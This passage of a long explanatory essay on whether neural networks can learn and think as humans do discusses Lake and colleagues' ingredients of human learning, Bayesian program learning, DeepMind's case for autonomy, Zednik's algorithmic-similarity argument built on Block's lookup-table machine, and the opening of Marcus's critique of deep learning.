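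Psychologists disagree about what form this knowledge takes. Some propose that people run a rough simulation, much like the software that moves objects in a video game. Peter Battaglia, Jessica Hamrick and Tenenbaum tested this in 2013 with towers of wooden blocks, and their simulation closely matched adults' predictions of whether and how a tower would fall. A simulation can also predict outcomes in situations it was not designed for, such as when someone glues two blocks together, bumps the table or replaces the wood with lead. A pattern recogniser might need new training for each.

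Researchers at Facebook took the other approach in 2016 and trained a network, PhysNet, to judge whether towers of two to four cubes would fall. It outperformed people on computer-generated images and matched them on real photographs. Its confidence correlated with people's across towers, but less closely than the simulation's had in Battaglia's experiments. The simulation was therefore the better account of how people make the judgement. PhysNet also needed between 100,000 and 200,000 training scenes to learn this one task. Lake and colleagues were unsure whether such a network could become as flexible as people without simulating objects, and hoped that someone would try.

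Intuitive psychology is the understanding that others have goals and beliefs and act on them. A person who watches an expert steer around the birds in *Frostbite* can infer that birds are dangerous without hitting one. Infants also expect agents to have goals and to pursue them efficiently, but researchers again disagree about what these expectations are based on. Infants might rely on visual cues. If one figure moves towards a box and another blocks its way, an infant using a simple cue would judge the second figure to be unfriendly. But the judgement reverses if the box contains something harmful that the first figure doesn't know about, and may change again if the first figure does know and wants it anyway. An account based on cues needs another exception for each variation.

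The alternative is that people assume others choose efficient means to their ends, and reason backwards from an action to the goals and beliefs behind it. Someone who walks past one café to reach another further away presumably prefers the second or thinks the first is closed, and an observer can infer this without a special cue for cafés. Lake and colleagues favour this account but admit that if human intuitive psychology consists only of cues, ordinary deep learning could probably acquire them. They said that nobody had yet applied deep networks to such scenes.

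### Handwritten characters as small programs

Lake and colleagues' other challenge is to learn a new written character as people do. The standard test of digit recognition provides 6,000 training images for each digit, and by 2012 the best networks misread only 0.2% of new images. A person can learn an unfamiliar letter from one image, and then recognise it in other people's handwriting, copy it, divide it into strokes and invent another letter in the same style.

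In 2015 Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, described a system that can do all of this. They called the method Bayesian program learning, or BPL. It represents each character as a small program for drawing it, and the program has an element of chance, so that running it twice gives two slightly different drawings. BPL builds a new character in four steps:

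1. It chooses how many pen strokes the character has, and how many simpler movements make up each stroke.
2. It picks those movements from a library, with each choice depending on the one before.
3. It gives each movement a definite shape and size.
4. It places each stroke, either independently or at the start, at the end or somewhere along an earlier stroke.

To draw an example, the program adds some unsteadiness of the hand, may shift or distort the whole figure, and turns the path of the pen into ink. If *ψ* is the character's program, *θ* one particular drawing and *I* the resulting image, then

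P(*ψ*, *θ*, *I*) = P(*ψ*) × P(*θ* | *ψ*) × P(*I* | *θ*)

Here P(*ψ*) is the probability of such a character, P(*θ* | *ψ*) is the probability that its program produces this drawing, and P(*I* | *θ*) is the probability that the drawing leaves this pattern of ink.

BPL learns a character by inferring from the image which program probably produced it. A capital T could be two straight strokes or one stroke that doubles back on itself. Suppose both programs would produce the image with a probability of 0.2, but the two-stroke program has a prior probability of 0.01 and the other 0.001. The products are 0.002 and 0.0002, so if these are the only candidates, BPL gives the two-stroke program a probability of about 91%. In practice there are far too many possible programs to check one by one, so a quick method proposes some plausible ones and BPL improves the best of these.

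Lake and colleagues collected drawings of 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets. BPL learned its library and probabilities from 30 of the alphabets and was tested on others. In each trial, the learner saw one image of a new character and had to find the same character, drawn by someone else, among 20 from the same alphabet. BPL fitted its programs for the first image to each of the 20 candidates and chose the candidate they explained best. The researchers repeated the test after training on only five alphabets, using two different sets of five.

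| Learner | Errors after training on 30 alphabets | Errors after training on five |
|---|---|---|
| BPL | 3.3% | 4.3% and 4.0% |
| Network designed for comparing pairs of images | 8.0% | not reported |
| Standard image-recognition network | 13.5% | 24.0% and 22.3% |

Forty people had an error rate of 4.5%, compared with 95% for guessing. BPL did about as well as people and better than the networks, and its performance barely dropped when it was trained on fewer alphabets. But for the training alphabets, BPL had recordings of how people moved the pen, while the networks had only the finished images. Some of its advantage may come from these richer data rather than its use of programs.

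The researchers then tested whether BPL's drawings looked human. Judges saw nine new examples of a character drawn by people and nine drawn by BPL, and had to say which set came from the machine. They were right 52% of the time (chance was 50%), and only 3 of 48 judges did reliably better than chance. When BPL invented new characters in the style of an alphabet, judges were right 49% of the time. They did better, at 59%, when they watched films of the characters being drawn. The films come closer to testing the drawing process, which BPL imitated well but not perfectly.

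It is less clear how far BPL explains human learning. BPL shows that a learner built this way can do what people do with one example, but Lake and colleagues say only that people "might be similar". They also mention things people do that BPL cannot, such as noticing from several examples that the bar across a 7 is optional.

### Compositionality, causal models and learning-to-learn

BPL uses three further ingredients, which the researchers tested by impairing the system. One is compositionality, which Fodor and Pylyshyn had used to argue that thought is made of symbols. Lake and colleagues argued that it also explains how people learn so fast. Someone who sees an unfamiliar two-wheeled vehicle already knows about wheels, platforms and handlebars, and has to learn only how they fit together. In the same way, a *Frostbite* player who represents every floe as an instance of the same thing needs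 to learn about floes only once. When the researchers allowed BPL only one stroke per character, so that it could not combine strokes, its error rate rose from 3.3% to 14.0%. Judges also told its drawings from people's more often, 65% of the time.

A causal model represents how something was produced, which a compositional system need not do. Many networks can generate convincing digits, but their steps bear little resemblance to writing, while BPL's roughly resemble it. When the researchers randomised what BPL had learned about the order and direction of strokes, judges who watched the films identified the machine 71% of the time instead of 59%. People also appear to use this kind of knowledge. Learning to write a new character in a particular way affects how a person later perceives and classifies it. People also connect "flammable" more closely with wood than with money, although both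 burn, because burning matters to what we do with wood. These findings show that causal knowledge shapes human concepts, but not that a learner without it must fail.

Learning-to-learn means using experience of earlier tasks to learn a new one faster. Learning from one example logically requires some prior knowledge of this sort, because a single drawing of a letter contains no information about how much drawings of it vary. BPL gets this knowledge from other alphabets, by seeing how much people's versions of the same letter differ. With that knowledge disrupted, its error rate was 11.0%, and judges could tell its drawings from people's 80% of the time. Five alphabets, containing about 150 characters, were enough for BPL, and Lake and colleagues estimate that a typical adult knows the equivalent of a few hundred characters at most. Networks can also learn to learn, by reusing features from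 one task in another. Lake and colleagues suspected that networks would gain more from this if the knowledge they reused was made of parts and causes.

### Fast inference and planning

Finding the right model among many rich ones can take a very long search, yet people understand a new scene in a fraction of a second. Lake and colleagues suggest that pattern recognition can speed up the search. A network can learn from problems that a slower method has solved to predict the answer directly, and the model is then used only to check or refine that prediction. If people do this, their answers to separate problems should influence each other, since the same shortcut produces them. One experiment from 2014 found some evidence of this.

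The brain also seems to have both a fast and a slow way of choosing actions. The firing of certain dopamine neurons closely follows the difference between the reward an animal expected and the one it got, which is the quantity model-free learning uses. Other evidence indicates that people and animals plan using an internal map of their surroundings. With practice, control seems to pass from planning to habit, which is quicker but less flexible.

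Planning with a model of the game helps a player adapt to the altered *Frostbite* goals. A player who knows that touching a bear is fatal can use the same knowledge to avoid bears under the usual goal and to seek one out when the goal is to die quickly. The DQN has stored how many points each action tends to bring, which is of little use once points no longer matter.

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had already combined the two methods. Its networks recognised promising moves, and a search through possible continuations tested them. Lake and colleagues admired it but pointed out that it learned Go less quickly and less flexibly than people do. It had learned from 28.4 million positions in human games and from perhaps 100 million games against itself, while Lee had probably played about 50,000 games in his life. A good human player could also adapt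 to a board with holes in it or a rule that the first capture wins, but AlphaGo would have needed reprogramming and retraining.

### Do people have such models?

Some commentators doubted that people's knowledge is as orderly as Lake and colleagues proposed. Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford compared it to case law, a loosely connected store of earlier cases, and noted that most people understand little about how a fridge stays cold. Ernest Davis and Marcus thought the proposed models were too causal and too complete. They argued that people can tell cats from dogs without knowing their biology, and can see that a tower will fall without knowing all the forces on it.

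Lake and colleagues accepted that recognising a fridge may well be pattern recognition, but replied that knowing it is heavy and rigid, and planning how to move it, probably draw on general knowledge of objects. They also said that the models they had in mind are much simpler than a physicist's, and that even a sketchy idea of how a fridge works is best described as a sketchy causal model. This is plausible, but it makes the proposal harder to test, because a critic can no longer refute it by showing that someone's understanding is shallow.

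Leyla Roskan Çağlar and Stephen José Hanson raised the opposite objection, arguing that networks do not merely recognise patterns but also build models, implicitly, in their connections. Lake and colleagues replied that the ingredients could be symbolic or not, and that what mattered was whether the learner could build models quickly and reuse them for new tasks. Researchers have since looked for causal models inside trained networks, and a later section describes the results.

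Lake and colleagues thought that psychology was, for the time being, a safer guide than neuroscience. Francis Crick had complained in 1989 that backpropagation seems to require signals to travel backwards along nerve fibres, but researchers who used it anyway built the best pattern recognisers in the world. Kriegeskorte and Mok (2017), in *Building machines that adapt and compute like brains*, argued that building humanlike machines is essential for computational neuroscience as well as for cognitive science.

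### Must the ingredients be built in?

Lake and colleagues tried to remain neutral on where the ingredients should come from, and critics on both sides objected. Elizabeth Spelke and Joseph Blass wanted AI systems to begin with the core knowledge that human infants have. Nineteen DeepMind researchers made the opposite case in a commentary, *Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves* (Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues, 2017). They agreed with the list of ingredients and with the claim that humanlike intelligence needs rich internal models, but they wanted to add autonomy. As far as possible, they argued, a machine should learn its own models, and how to use them, without an engineer designing them for each subject.

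Their main argument is that a method that needs a hand-made model for each subject won't scale, because there are many subjects nobody can model by hand. Engineers can write down a good deal of physics and psychology because both have mature sciences, and they can guess that letters are made of strokes. But nobody has a comparable theory of conversation, Japanese cooking or ice skating. Even the game *Frostbite* involves knowledge of igloos, cold water and polar bears.

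Botvinick and colleagues also questioned whether BPL had learned from so little data. Lake and colleagues had complained that a rival network by Danilo Rezende and others, which could produce new examples of a character after seeing one, needed extensive training beforehand. Botvinick and colleagues replied that BPL depended on pretraining too, because its designers had drawn on their own long experience of writing when they decided to have it build characters from strokes. Rezende's network could also learn faces without any change to its design, but BPL could not, because it could represent only strokes.

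This is a strong point against BPL as engineering but a weaker one against BPL as a theory of people, because people also know that letters are made with a pen before they see a new one. Lake and colleagues had already conceded that people probably learn some of the structure built into BPL, and that a humanlike machine should learn it too.

DeepMind's idea of autonomy also allowed for some built-in knowledge. Image-recognition networks have a built-in assumption that an object is the same wherever it appears in the picture. Researchers could build in equally general assumptions about objects and relations, and leave the rest to learning. Battaglia and others had done this in 2016 with a network that learned how groups of objects move and then made predictions for groups of sizes it had never seen. Lake and colleagues had named that kind of generalisation as a challenge that network researchers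 had yet to take on. Botvinick and colleagues also pointed to networks with a memory that stores new information at once, without slow changes to the connections. Such a memory resembles the registers that Marcus had thought the brain must have.

In their reply, Lake and colleagues agreed that machines should learn for themselves, as children do, and thought that DeepMind should pursue its approach vigorously. But they pointed out that evolution may equip children from birth with mechanisms that amount to a highly engineered design. They doubted that a fairly generic network would develop real intuitive physics, intuitive psychology or compositionality just by adjusting its connections to reduce error. Evolution could change the brain's structure as well as the strengths of its connections, and a machine might need a similar search over possible designs, which would be slow and expensive.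 They preferred to build in a few well-supported ingredients, find out which combinations worked, and then study how a machine could learn them. They noted that AlphaGo also had built-in knowledge, such as how many stones a move would capture.

By this stage the two sides differed mainly on research strategy. A third line of work focused more on how learners get their experience. Oudeyer, a researcher in developmental robotics, argued that researchers should combine deep learning with curiosity, social learning and a body, which are important parts of autonomous learning that other branches of AI already had.

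Lake and colleagues claimed that humanlike learning needs ingredients such as intuitive physics, an understanding of other minds and causal reasoning, and that the neural networks of 2016 mostly lacked them. They did not claim that neural networks cannot learn to think as people do, though later readers have sometimes taken them to say so. They expected future networks to look very different and thought these might have the missing ingredients, either built in or learned from related tasks. They also discussed the hope that much more data, richer tasks and more computing power would be enough by themselves, which they thought deserved further exploration, though they were not sure it was realistic. If a later network learned the ingredients from data alone, it would show that their doubt about the method was wrong but leave their account of human learning intact.

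Some of them have continued to favour explicit models. Tenenbaum is a co-author of *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People*, in which Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) accepted large language models as useful tools but argued that training on more data and feedback had produced systems that imitate human behaviour without reliably reasoning about the world or other minds. They proposed that engineers give such systems explicit, structured models of both, because abilities that emerge from training for other purposes may be brittle.

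## 2017–2018: Zednik on whether learned algorithms could match the brain's

Lake and colleagues wanted engineers to give machines some of the ingredients of human learning. At about the same time, the philosopher Carlos Zednik, then at the University of Magdeburg, asked whether computers might come to think as people do without such help, by learning from the same world. His three-page answer appeared in 2018 in Müller's collection of conference papers, *Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence 2017*. It starts from a thought experiment that Ned Block used to show that a machine could hold a sensible conversation without being intelligent.

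### A machine that looks up every reply

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) argued against the view that intelligence is only a matter of what a system can do. By "intelligent" he meant having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than others. He considered Turing's test a weak version of the view he opposed because it depends on the judge, who may be suspicious enough to reject an intelligent machine for its mechanical style or gullible enough to accept a mindless program. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words such as "father". His secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

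Block therefore improved the view before attacking it. In his version, a system has conversational intelligence if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. Because only the capacity is required, people who are paralysed or pretending to be stupid still qualify. The judge's skill no longer matters, because the replies must be sensible whatever anyone says.

He then described a machine that has this capacity. Two people can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. Suppose an enormous team of programmers lists every one in which one party's remarks make sense, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine stores the list. When the interrogator types a sentence, it finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types the second sentence from it. After each later remark, it does the same with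 the conversations that match the whole exchange so far.

The machine would reply sensibly to anything for an hour, but Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun for that exact point in the conversation. Block compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other, so the brilliance of his games comes from the grandmasters. Block calls his view psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it.

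This doctrine allows intelligent beings to think in different ways. Block imagines Martians who trade with us, read our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose psychology works differently. For instance, we might reason directly with sentences of our language, while they first translate everything into a logical notation. Block thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent for that. He claims only that at least one kind of processing, a very simple search through stored answers, cannot amount to intelligence. He thinks a table of such answers would be just as unintelligent if it had come about by cosmic accident instead of being written by programmers.

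An obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block takes an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words and assumes, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 such sentences, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. This is a fair reply when the target is a definition, but it limits what we can learn from the example about real computers. A computer that converses well for an hour cannot be looking up whole conversations, and we cannot conclude from Block's argument whether the method it does use is intelligent.

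### Objections from Ben-Yami and McDermott

Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that Block's machine lacks intelligence, but argues that this is because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. He concludes that the example supports a form of behaviourism. He follows Wittgenstein in holding that, as far as psychology is concerned, there may be chaos inside.

Ben-Yami's objection works only if the machine's behaviour differs somewhere from a person's. It does not differ within the hour, because Block stipulates that every reply is sensible. A critic could point to what happens afterwards, when the stored conversations run out. Block had already answered that people stop too, when they die, and that the programmers could make the list long enough for a lifetime. The critic might reply that people with unlimited memory who never got bored could in principle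 go on for ever, but this separates memory from language and motivation, which is already a theory of what goes on inside people. Block also describes a version in which the programmers keep adding to the list without ever seeing the questions. It's hard to see what behaviour would distinguish that version from a person, so Ben-Yami's objection seems weak against it.

Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, thought Block might be wrong about the machine itself. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013), he starts with its size. He limits the judge to 500 characters a turn, mostly drawn from the 10,000 most common words, which still allows about 10³⁶⁷ different remarks in a single turn. The observable universe has a volume of only about 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths, a tiny unit used in physics. A table for the whole hour would have about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ entries.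 McDermott thinks people who find the machine easy to imagine are really picturing a chatbot with a few more tricks, which could not pass the test.

His main argument starts from a program that does think. Suppose that a computer could run an accurate model of Aunt Bertha's mind, including her belief that her husband's name is Herb. A programmer wants it to answer faster and uses a common technique, which is to work out results in advance:

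1. The programmer's software lists every possible first remark by the judge.
2. For each remark, it works out what the model would reply and how its beliefs would change.
3. It stores the reply, then does the same for every possible second remark, and continues until the hour is full.

By the end, the program contains only stored replies. The belief about Herb is gone, because every answer that depended on it is already in the table. Yet each step was a routine change that left the program's behaviour the same. McDermott asks when the program stopped being intelligent and finds no plausible answer. He concludes that if the model had mental states, the table has them too.

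This argument has two weaknesses. First, many gradual changes make a real difference without a sharp boundary, as when a man goes bald. Second, McDermott's own rules count against him. He rules out a table filled by a team of actors who imagine every conversation, because it would only transmit their thoughts after a delay. But to fill his own table, the software has to work through everything the model would do in response to every possible remark. If the model thinks when it runs, then presumably the thinking takes place while the software fills the table, and the table plays back the results, as the actors' table would. McDermott calls the software's steps mindless, but each step of the original program may be equally mindless.

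Block's verdict therefore looks sound, although it depends on an intuition about an object that nobody will ever see. If the verdict is sound, two systems can be the same at Marr's computational level even though only one of them is intelligent.

### Zednik's argument in steps

*Will Machine Learning Yield Machine Intelligence?* uses Block's machine as a reason to look beyond behaviour. Zednik wrote in continuous prose, so the numbered version of the argument below is a reconstruction.

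1. A computer might match human behaviour in any number of areas and still not be intelligent, so we have reason to look for a criterion that does not depend on behaviour.
2. A machine is intelligent if its algorithms, meaning its rules and representations, are similar to those of human brains. Zednik calls this the Algorithmic Similarity criterion.
3. It is hard to know which algorithms a trained computer has acquired, and so whether it meets the criterion. This is the Black Box Problem.
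4. Explainable AI, the research that tries to make trained systems understandable, may eventually reveal those algorithms. If they resemble the brain's, we will have evidence of machine intelligence.
5. Trained computers increasingly learn from the same material as people, including books, news, pictures and videos.
6. They also increasingly operate in the same surroundings. A self-driving car has to learn to use the roads that human drivers use, and it may learn to rely on road signs much as they do.
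7. The algorithms that a computer acquires depend more on its experience than on its artificial construction.
8. Trained computers are therefore likely to acquire algorithms similar to the brain's (from 5, 6 and 7).
9. Machine learning may therefore produce intelligent machines (from 2 and 8).

Zednik calls a computer's learning material its "nurture" and its place in a real environment its "situatedness". Both are meant to give reason to expect algorithms similar to the brain's before anyone looks inside the machines, whereas explainable AI would supply evidence afterwards. He leans cautiously towards the view that learned algorithms could match the brain's, writing that machine learning "may really bring about an age of thinking machines".

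Under Zednik's criterion, similarity is enough for intelligence, but he allows that there may be other ways for a machine to be intelligent. He therefore need not deny that Block's Martians are intelligent, or that a computer could be intelligent if it reasoned well by methods no brain uses. But he concludes that if explainable AI fails, or shows that a computer's algorithms are unlike the brain's, we will have no evidence for or against the computer's intelligence.

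That seems too weak, given where the argument began. Suppose researchers examine a fluent chatbot and find Block's table inside. Block would conclude that the chatbot is not intelligent, but Zednik's criterion would leave the question open. To agree with Block, Zednik would have to add that some kinds of processing are too simple for intelligence. Block believed this, but he admitted that he could not say exactly what the necessary "richness" of processing consists of. Even with both conditions, we could judge only machines that work much like brains or much like tables, and most machines that interest us probably work like neither.

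### Testing networks as psychologists test children

Zednik describes two branches of explainable AI. In one, researchers change the training so that a computer also learns to produce explanations of what it does. These explanations may be useful, but they are doubtful evidence about algorithms, since they may describe a rule the system didn't follow. In the other, researchers study the trained system with mathematical tools, visualisations and experiments. One of Zednik's examples is *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), in which Ritter, Barrett and colleagues borrowed a method from research on children.

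A child who hears a new word for an object has to guess what else the word applies to. An experimenter might call an unusually shaped blue object a "dax", then show the child a red object of the same shape and a blue one of a different shape, and ask which is also a dax. Children tend to choose by shape. This shape bias is an inductive bias, and it helps them because things that share a name, such as cups, more often share a shape than a colour.

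Ritter and colleagues tested networks that had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and could learn a new category from one example. They used sets of pictures modelled on the original experiments. Like the participants in those experiments, the networks tended to categorise objects by shape rather than colour, a bias that ordinary accuracy scores would not have shown.

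Ritter and colleagues then compared networks of identical design that started from different random connection strengths. The networks were almost equally accurate, but their preference for shape varied greatly. It also rose and fell within a single network during training.

The study gives Zednik's argument some support, since networks that learned from photographs acquired a preference that children also have. But if experience largely determined what a network learns, networks with the same design and training pictures should have ended up much alike. Instead, the strength of their preference varied, and this difference did not show in their accuracy. Zednik could answer that a stronger or weaker preference is not a different algorithm, and that children probably vary as well. Whether that answer works depends on when he would count two algorithms as different, which he does not explain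 in the chapter.

The researchers also had to infer the bias from the networks' choices, as psychologists usually do with people. A large enough table of the kind Block described could contain the choices of a child with a strong shape bias.

### What an explanation has to contain

A year later, Zednik returned to the problem in *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), which argues that trained computers are hard to understand both because they have so many connections and because their engineers have little control over individual ones. The engineers choose a learning method and an environment and leave the rest to training. Zednik regards this lack of control as an advantage for performance, since it allows the computer to find solutions that people would not have thought of.

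Reading off the connection strengths does not solve the problem, because the engineers usually have all of those numbers already and are often the first to ask for an explanation. Zednik adapts a definition by the philosopher Paul Humphreys, under which a system is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of the elements relevant to explaining it. Opacity is therefore always relative to a person, and different people need to know different things.

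Zednik's example is a program that helps a bank decide on loans. The clerk who enters the data must know the format for a date of birth. The employee who decides on the loan must know that an output of 0.794 means a high risk. A rejected applicant wants to know which facts counted against them, and the engineers want to know how the program works so they can improve it. Zednik uses Marr's levels to sort these needs into four questions. The answers below are invented to show how they differ.

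| Question | Marr's level | An answer for the bank's program |
|---|---|---|
| What does it do? | Computational | It turns an applicant's details into an estimate of risk |
| Why does it do that? | Computational | Earlier applicants with similar details often repaid late |
| How does it do it? | Algorithmic | It compares income with the size of the loan, then adjusts for age |
| Where does it do it? | Implementation | One group of units represents income and another combines it with the loan |

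The Algorithmic Similarity criterion concerns how a machine processes information. An applicant or a court may be entirely satisfied with an explanation that leaves this open. One popular technique highlights the parts of a picture that most influenced a network's decision. This helps to show what the network responds to, but two networks could respond to the same parts and process them differently. Explainable AI could therefore be very useful in practice without showing whether any machine meets Zednik's criterion. Researchers have since tried to find out more directly how trained networks work by studying their internal computations, and a later section covers their findings.

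Zednik borrows from cognitive science because he thinks explaining a trained computer is similar to explaining a person. That is reasonable, but it raises a difficulty that his chapter does not discuss. Even a complete description of a computer's algorithms would not show whether they are like the brain's unless we also knew the brain's algorithms. Psychologists have argued since the 1980s about how people form the past tense, and the algorithms behind most of what we do are at least as uncertain.

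### How similar is similar enough?

Two people work out 17 × 6 in their heads. One adds 10 × 6 and 7 × 6 to get 60 + 42 = 102. The other subtracts 3 × 6 from 20 × 6 to get 120 − 18 = 102. Their algorithms are the same when described broadly, as replacing a hard multiplication with two easy ones and combining the results, but different when the description includes which numbers they multiply and whether they add or subtract.

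Whether a machine meets the criterion depends on how detailed the description is. If similarity has to hold in fine detail, the two people are not similar to each other, and hardly any machine could be similar to both. If a very broad description is enough, almost any program that breaks a problem into parts will qualify. Zednik does not say which level of detail he means. A natural standard would be to count a machine as similar if it differs from people no more than they differ from one another. Researchers could apply this standard task by task, but they would first have to find out how much people differ, which they do not know for most tasks.

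The criterion also needs to specify which algorithms matter. The brain has a procedure for keeping our breathing regular, but a hospital ventilator that copied it would not be intelligent. Nor would a calculator that multiplied long numbers column by column, as children learn to do at school. Taken literally, Zednik's criterion might count both as intelligent. He presumably means that a machine should share many of the algorithms we use in thinking, across a wide range of tasks. This version is more plausible but much harder to meet. A network's resemblance to the brain in one task, such as recognising objects, would then be weak evidence that it is intelligent.

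Some philosophers would reject the criterion however precise it became. Zednik acknowledges in a note that anyone impressed by John Searle's Chinese Room will disagree with it. In that 1980 thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rule book for handling Chinese characters. His written answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. If he is right, a computer could run exactly the brain's algorithms and still understand nothing.

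Zednik does not argue against Searle, but McDermott does so briefly. McDermott accuses Searle of imagining a person in place of one part of a computer, then assuming that the whole computer has only that person's mental states. The man in the room doesn't understand Chinese, but neither does any single part of a Chinese speaker's brain. This is a good reply to the example, though it does not prove that the whole system understands.

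Block raises a related worry that is harder for Zednik to dismiss. He imagines a robot with a complete description of your psychology in its memory. When someone asks the robot who its favourite philosopher is, it works out from the description that you would say "Heraclitus", and gives that answer. Block doubts that the robot has thought about philosophers, because it has only calculated what you would think. Unlike Searle, he allows that programs might think. For him, it depends on whether the robot's own states cause one another in the same pattern as our mental states do. Zednik's criterion can accommodate this point if having an algorithm means carrying out its steps rather than predicting their results. But a researcher who finds an accurate description of human thinking inside a machine will still have to find out how the machine uses it.

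### Does the same experience teach the same algorithm?

Zednik's argument depends mainly on the claim that experience matters more than construction. He accepts that trained computers are built quite differently from people, and that many learning methods, including backpropagation, are biologically implausible. But he argues that, to the extent that nurture determines the algorithms, computers with a nurture like ours will probably acquire algorithms like ours.

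Experience alone cannot determine which algorithm a learner acquires. Marcus's network and the people he questioned inferred different rules from the same four pairs of binary numbers. Zednik's road sign example raises the same issue. A human driver reads a stop sign as an instruction from the authorities. A car could learn to brake for red octagons, or at places where other cars usually stop. On ordinary roads, the driver and both kinds of car would stop at the same junctions. They would behave differently only in unusual cases, such as a stop sign printed on an advertisement or one that workers had put up that morning.

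Zednik could reply that the real world contains many unusual cases, which is why he emphasises realistic environments. A car that brakes for red octagons on advertisements will cause accidents, and further training would then correct it. The more varied the environment, the fewer procedures can cope with all of it. This is the best reason to accept his argument, and it suggests that a computer with broad experience is more likely to resemble us than one with narrow experience. But a procedure only has to be good enough for its environment, so there is no guarantee that just one will survive or that it will be ours.

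Our own algorithms also reflect our limitations. People can keep only a few things in mind at once, so they group them, use rules of thumb and write things down. A computer that can store every number exactly doesn't need these methods, even if it faces the same problems. Zednik's own 2019 paper supplies evidence for this. It mentions chess programs that may extend human theory in unexpected ways. It also attributes a network's connection strengths to the learning method and the environment acting together, a weaker claim than his earlier argument needs.

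It is also debatable how closely a computer's nurture resembles ours. Zednik counts as nurture the text people write for each other, such as books, news articles and Twitter posts, along with the images and videos they share online. Children learn from such material too, but only after several years of handling objects, moving about and talking with people who respond to them. Writers assume that background, so they rarely mention that a dropped cup falls or that a person behind a door cannot see through it. A computer that learns only from text has to infer such facts from indirect evidence, and might do so differently from a child.

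On the other hand, text can set out the steps of someone's reasoning, which a child's surroundings mostly do not. A computer that learns to continue worked solutions from textbooks may learn those steps as well. Even so, people often write down a tidier argument than the one they first thought of, and nobody writes down how they recognise a face. Text therefore seems more likely to teach a machine the methods people use deliberately and can describe than the ones they use without noticing.

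Zednik concedes in a note that his view of nurture is "an admittedly strong empiricist thesis", meaning that it attributes nearly everything to experience. For readers who find it too strong, he points to the proposals of Lake and colleagues for adding known principles of human learning to machines. The argument would then not rely on experience alone, which makes his conclusion more plausible but also changes the prediction. Algorithms like the brain's would depend partly on engineers knowing which principles to build in, and Lake and colleagues disagreed with DeepMind about whether engineers should build them in at all.

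## 2018–2025: Marcus's critique of deep learning

By the start of 2018, companies had put billions of dollars into deep learning. Andrew Ng, who had led AI groups at Google and Baidu, had suggested that AI could soon automate almost any mental task that takes a person less than a second. Marcus disagreed in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), which listed ten concerns about the technique and argued that the new networks still had a weakness he had found in much smaller ones twenty years earlier.

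### Ten concerns and what connects them

Marcus thought that networks could interpolate, or work out answers for cases between known examples, but had no general way to extrapolate beyond those examples. He still illustrated this with the network that learned to copy even numbers but failed on odd ones. Several of the ten concerns follow from this failure to extrapolate.

| What the concerns are about | The concerns | Do they follow from the failure to extrapolate? |
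|---|---|---|
| New cases | Deep learning needs a great deal of data, transfers poorly to altered tasks, struggles with open-ended inference, is easy to fool and presumes a stable world | Yes. Marcus derives the first four from it, and the fifth follows in the same way |
| What a network represents | It has no natural way to handle hierarchical structure, makes little use of prior knowledge and cannot inherently tell causation from correlation | Mostly not, though they may help to explain the failure |
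| Working with networks | They are hard to understand and hard to build reliable products from | Partly. Nobody can guarantee how a network will behave on unfamiliar data, but its opacity is a separate problem |

A network that can only interpolate between its training examples needs examples close to every case it will meet, which takes a lot of data. Someone can try to fool it with a case far from all of them. For example, researchers lightly defaced a stop sign, and a network mistook it for a speed limit sign. The world can also change so that new cases no longer resemble the examples. Google Flu Trends estimated the spread of flu from people's searches and did well at first, but it missed the peak of the 2013 season.

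Marcus also had concerns about representation. He thought that networks treated sentences too much like flat lists of words to handle their structure reliably. In his example, which begins "the teenager who previously crossed the Atlantic set a record", the teenager set the record, although "the Atlantic" stands next to "set". His example for causation was that children learn more words as they get taller. A network can easily learn this correlation without representing that growing up causes both. Such a network might interpolate perfectly and still wrongly predict that increasing a child's height alone would increase the child's vocabulary.

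### Distractor sentences and an altered game

Robin Jia and Percy Liang had tested networks that answer a question by picking out words from a passage. According to one passage, John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. When asked which quarterback was 38 in that game, a network correctly answered "John Elway". Jia and Liang then added an irrelevant sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean, who wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", and the network answered "Jeff Dean". Across sixteen models, adding such sentences cut mean accuracy from 75% to 36%.

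The added sentence resembles the question because both mention a quarterback, a number in the thirties and a bowl with a Roman numeral. The networks had apparently learned to look for similar wording, which usually works. Because Jia and Liang designed their sentences to mislead, the 36% score does not measure how well the networks would do on ordinary new text. But the drop suggests the original scores overstated how well the networks understood what they read.

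Marcus's other main example was *Breakout*, an Atari game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. According to a widely shared video, DeepMind's DQN system "realizes" after 240 minutes of training that the best method is to dig a tunnel through the wall. Marcus replied that the system did not understand what a wall or a tunnel was. Researchers at Vicarious had tested a more efficient successor, which failed when they changed the height of the paddle or put a wall in the middle of the screen.

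Vicarious was promoting its own alternative, which handled several such changes but apparently couldn't learn as many different games. The result still fits Marcus's explanation. The paddle had always been at the same height in training, so nothing in the data indicated that its height was unimportant, just as nothing in the copying network's data indicated that the last digit should be treated like the others. People start out assuming that such differences don't matter.

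### Learning a word from its definition

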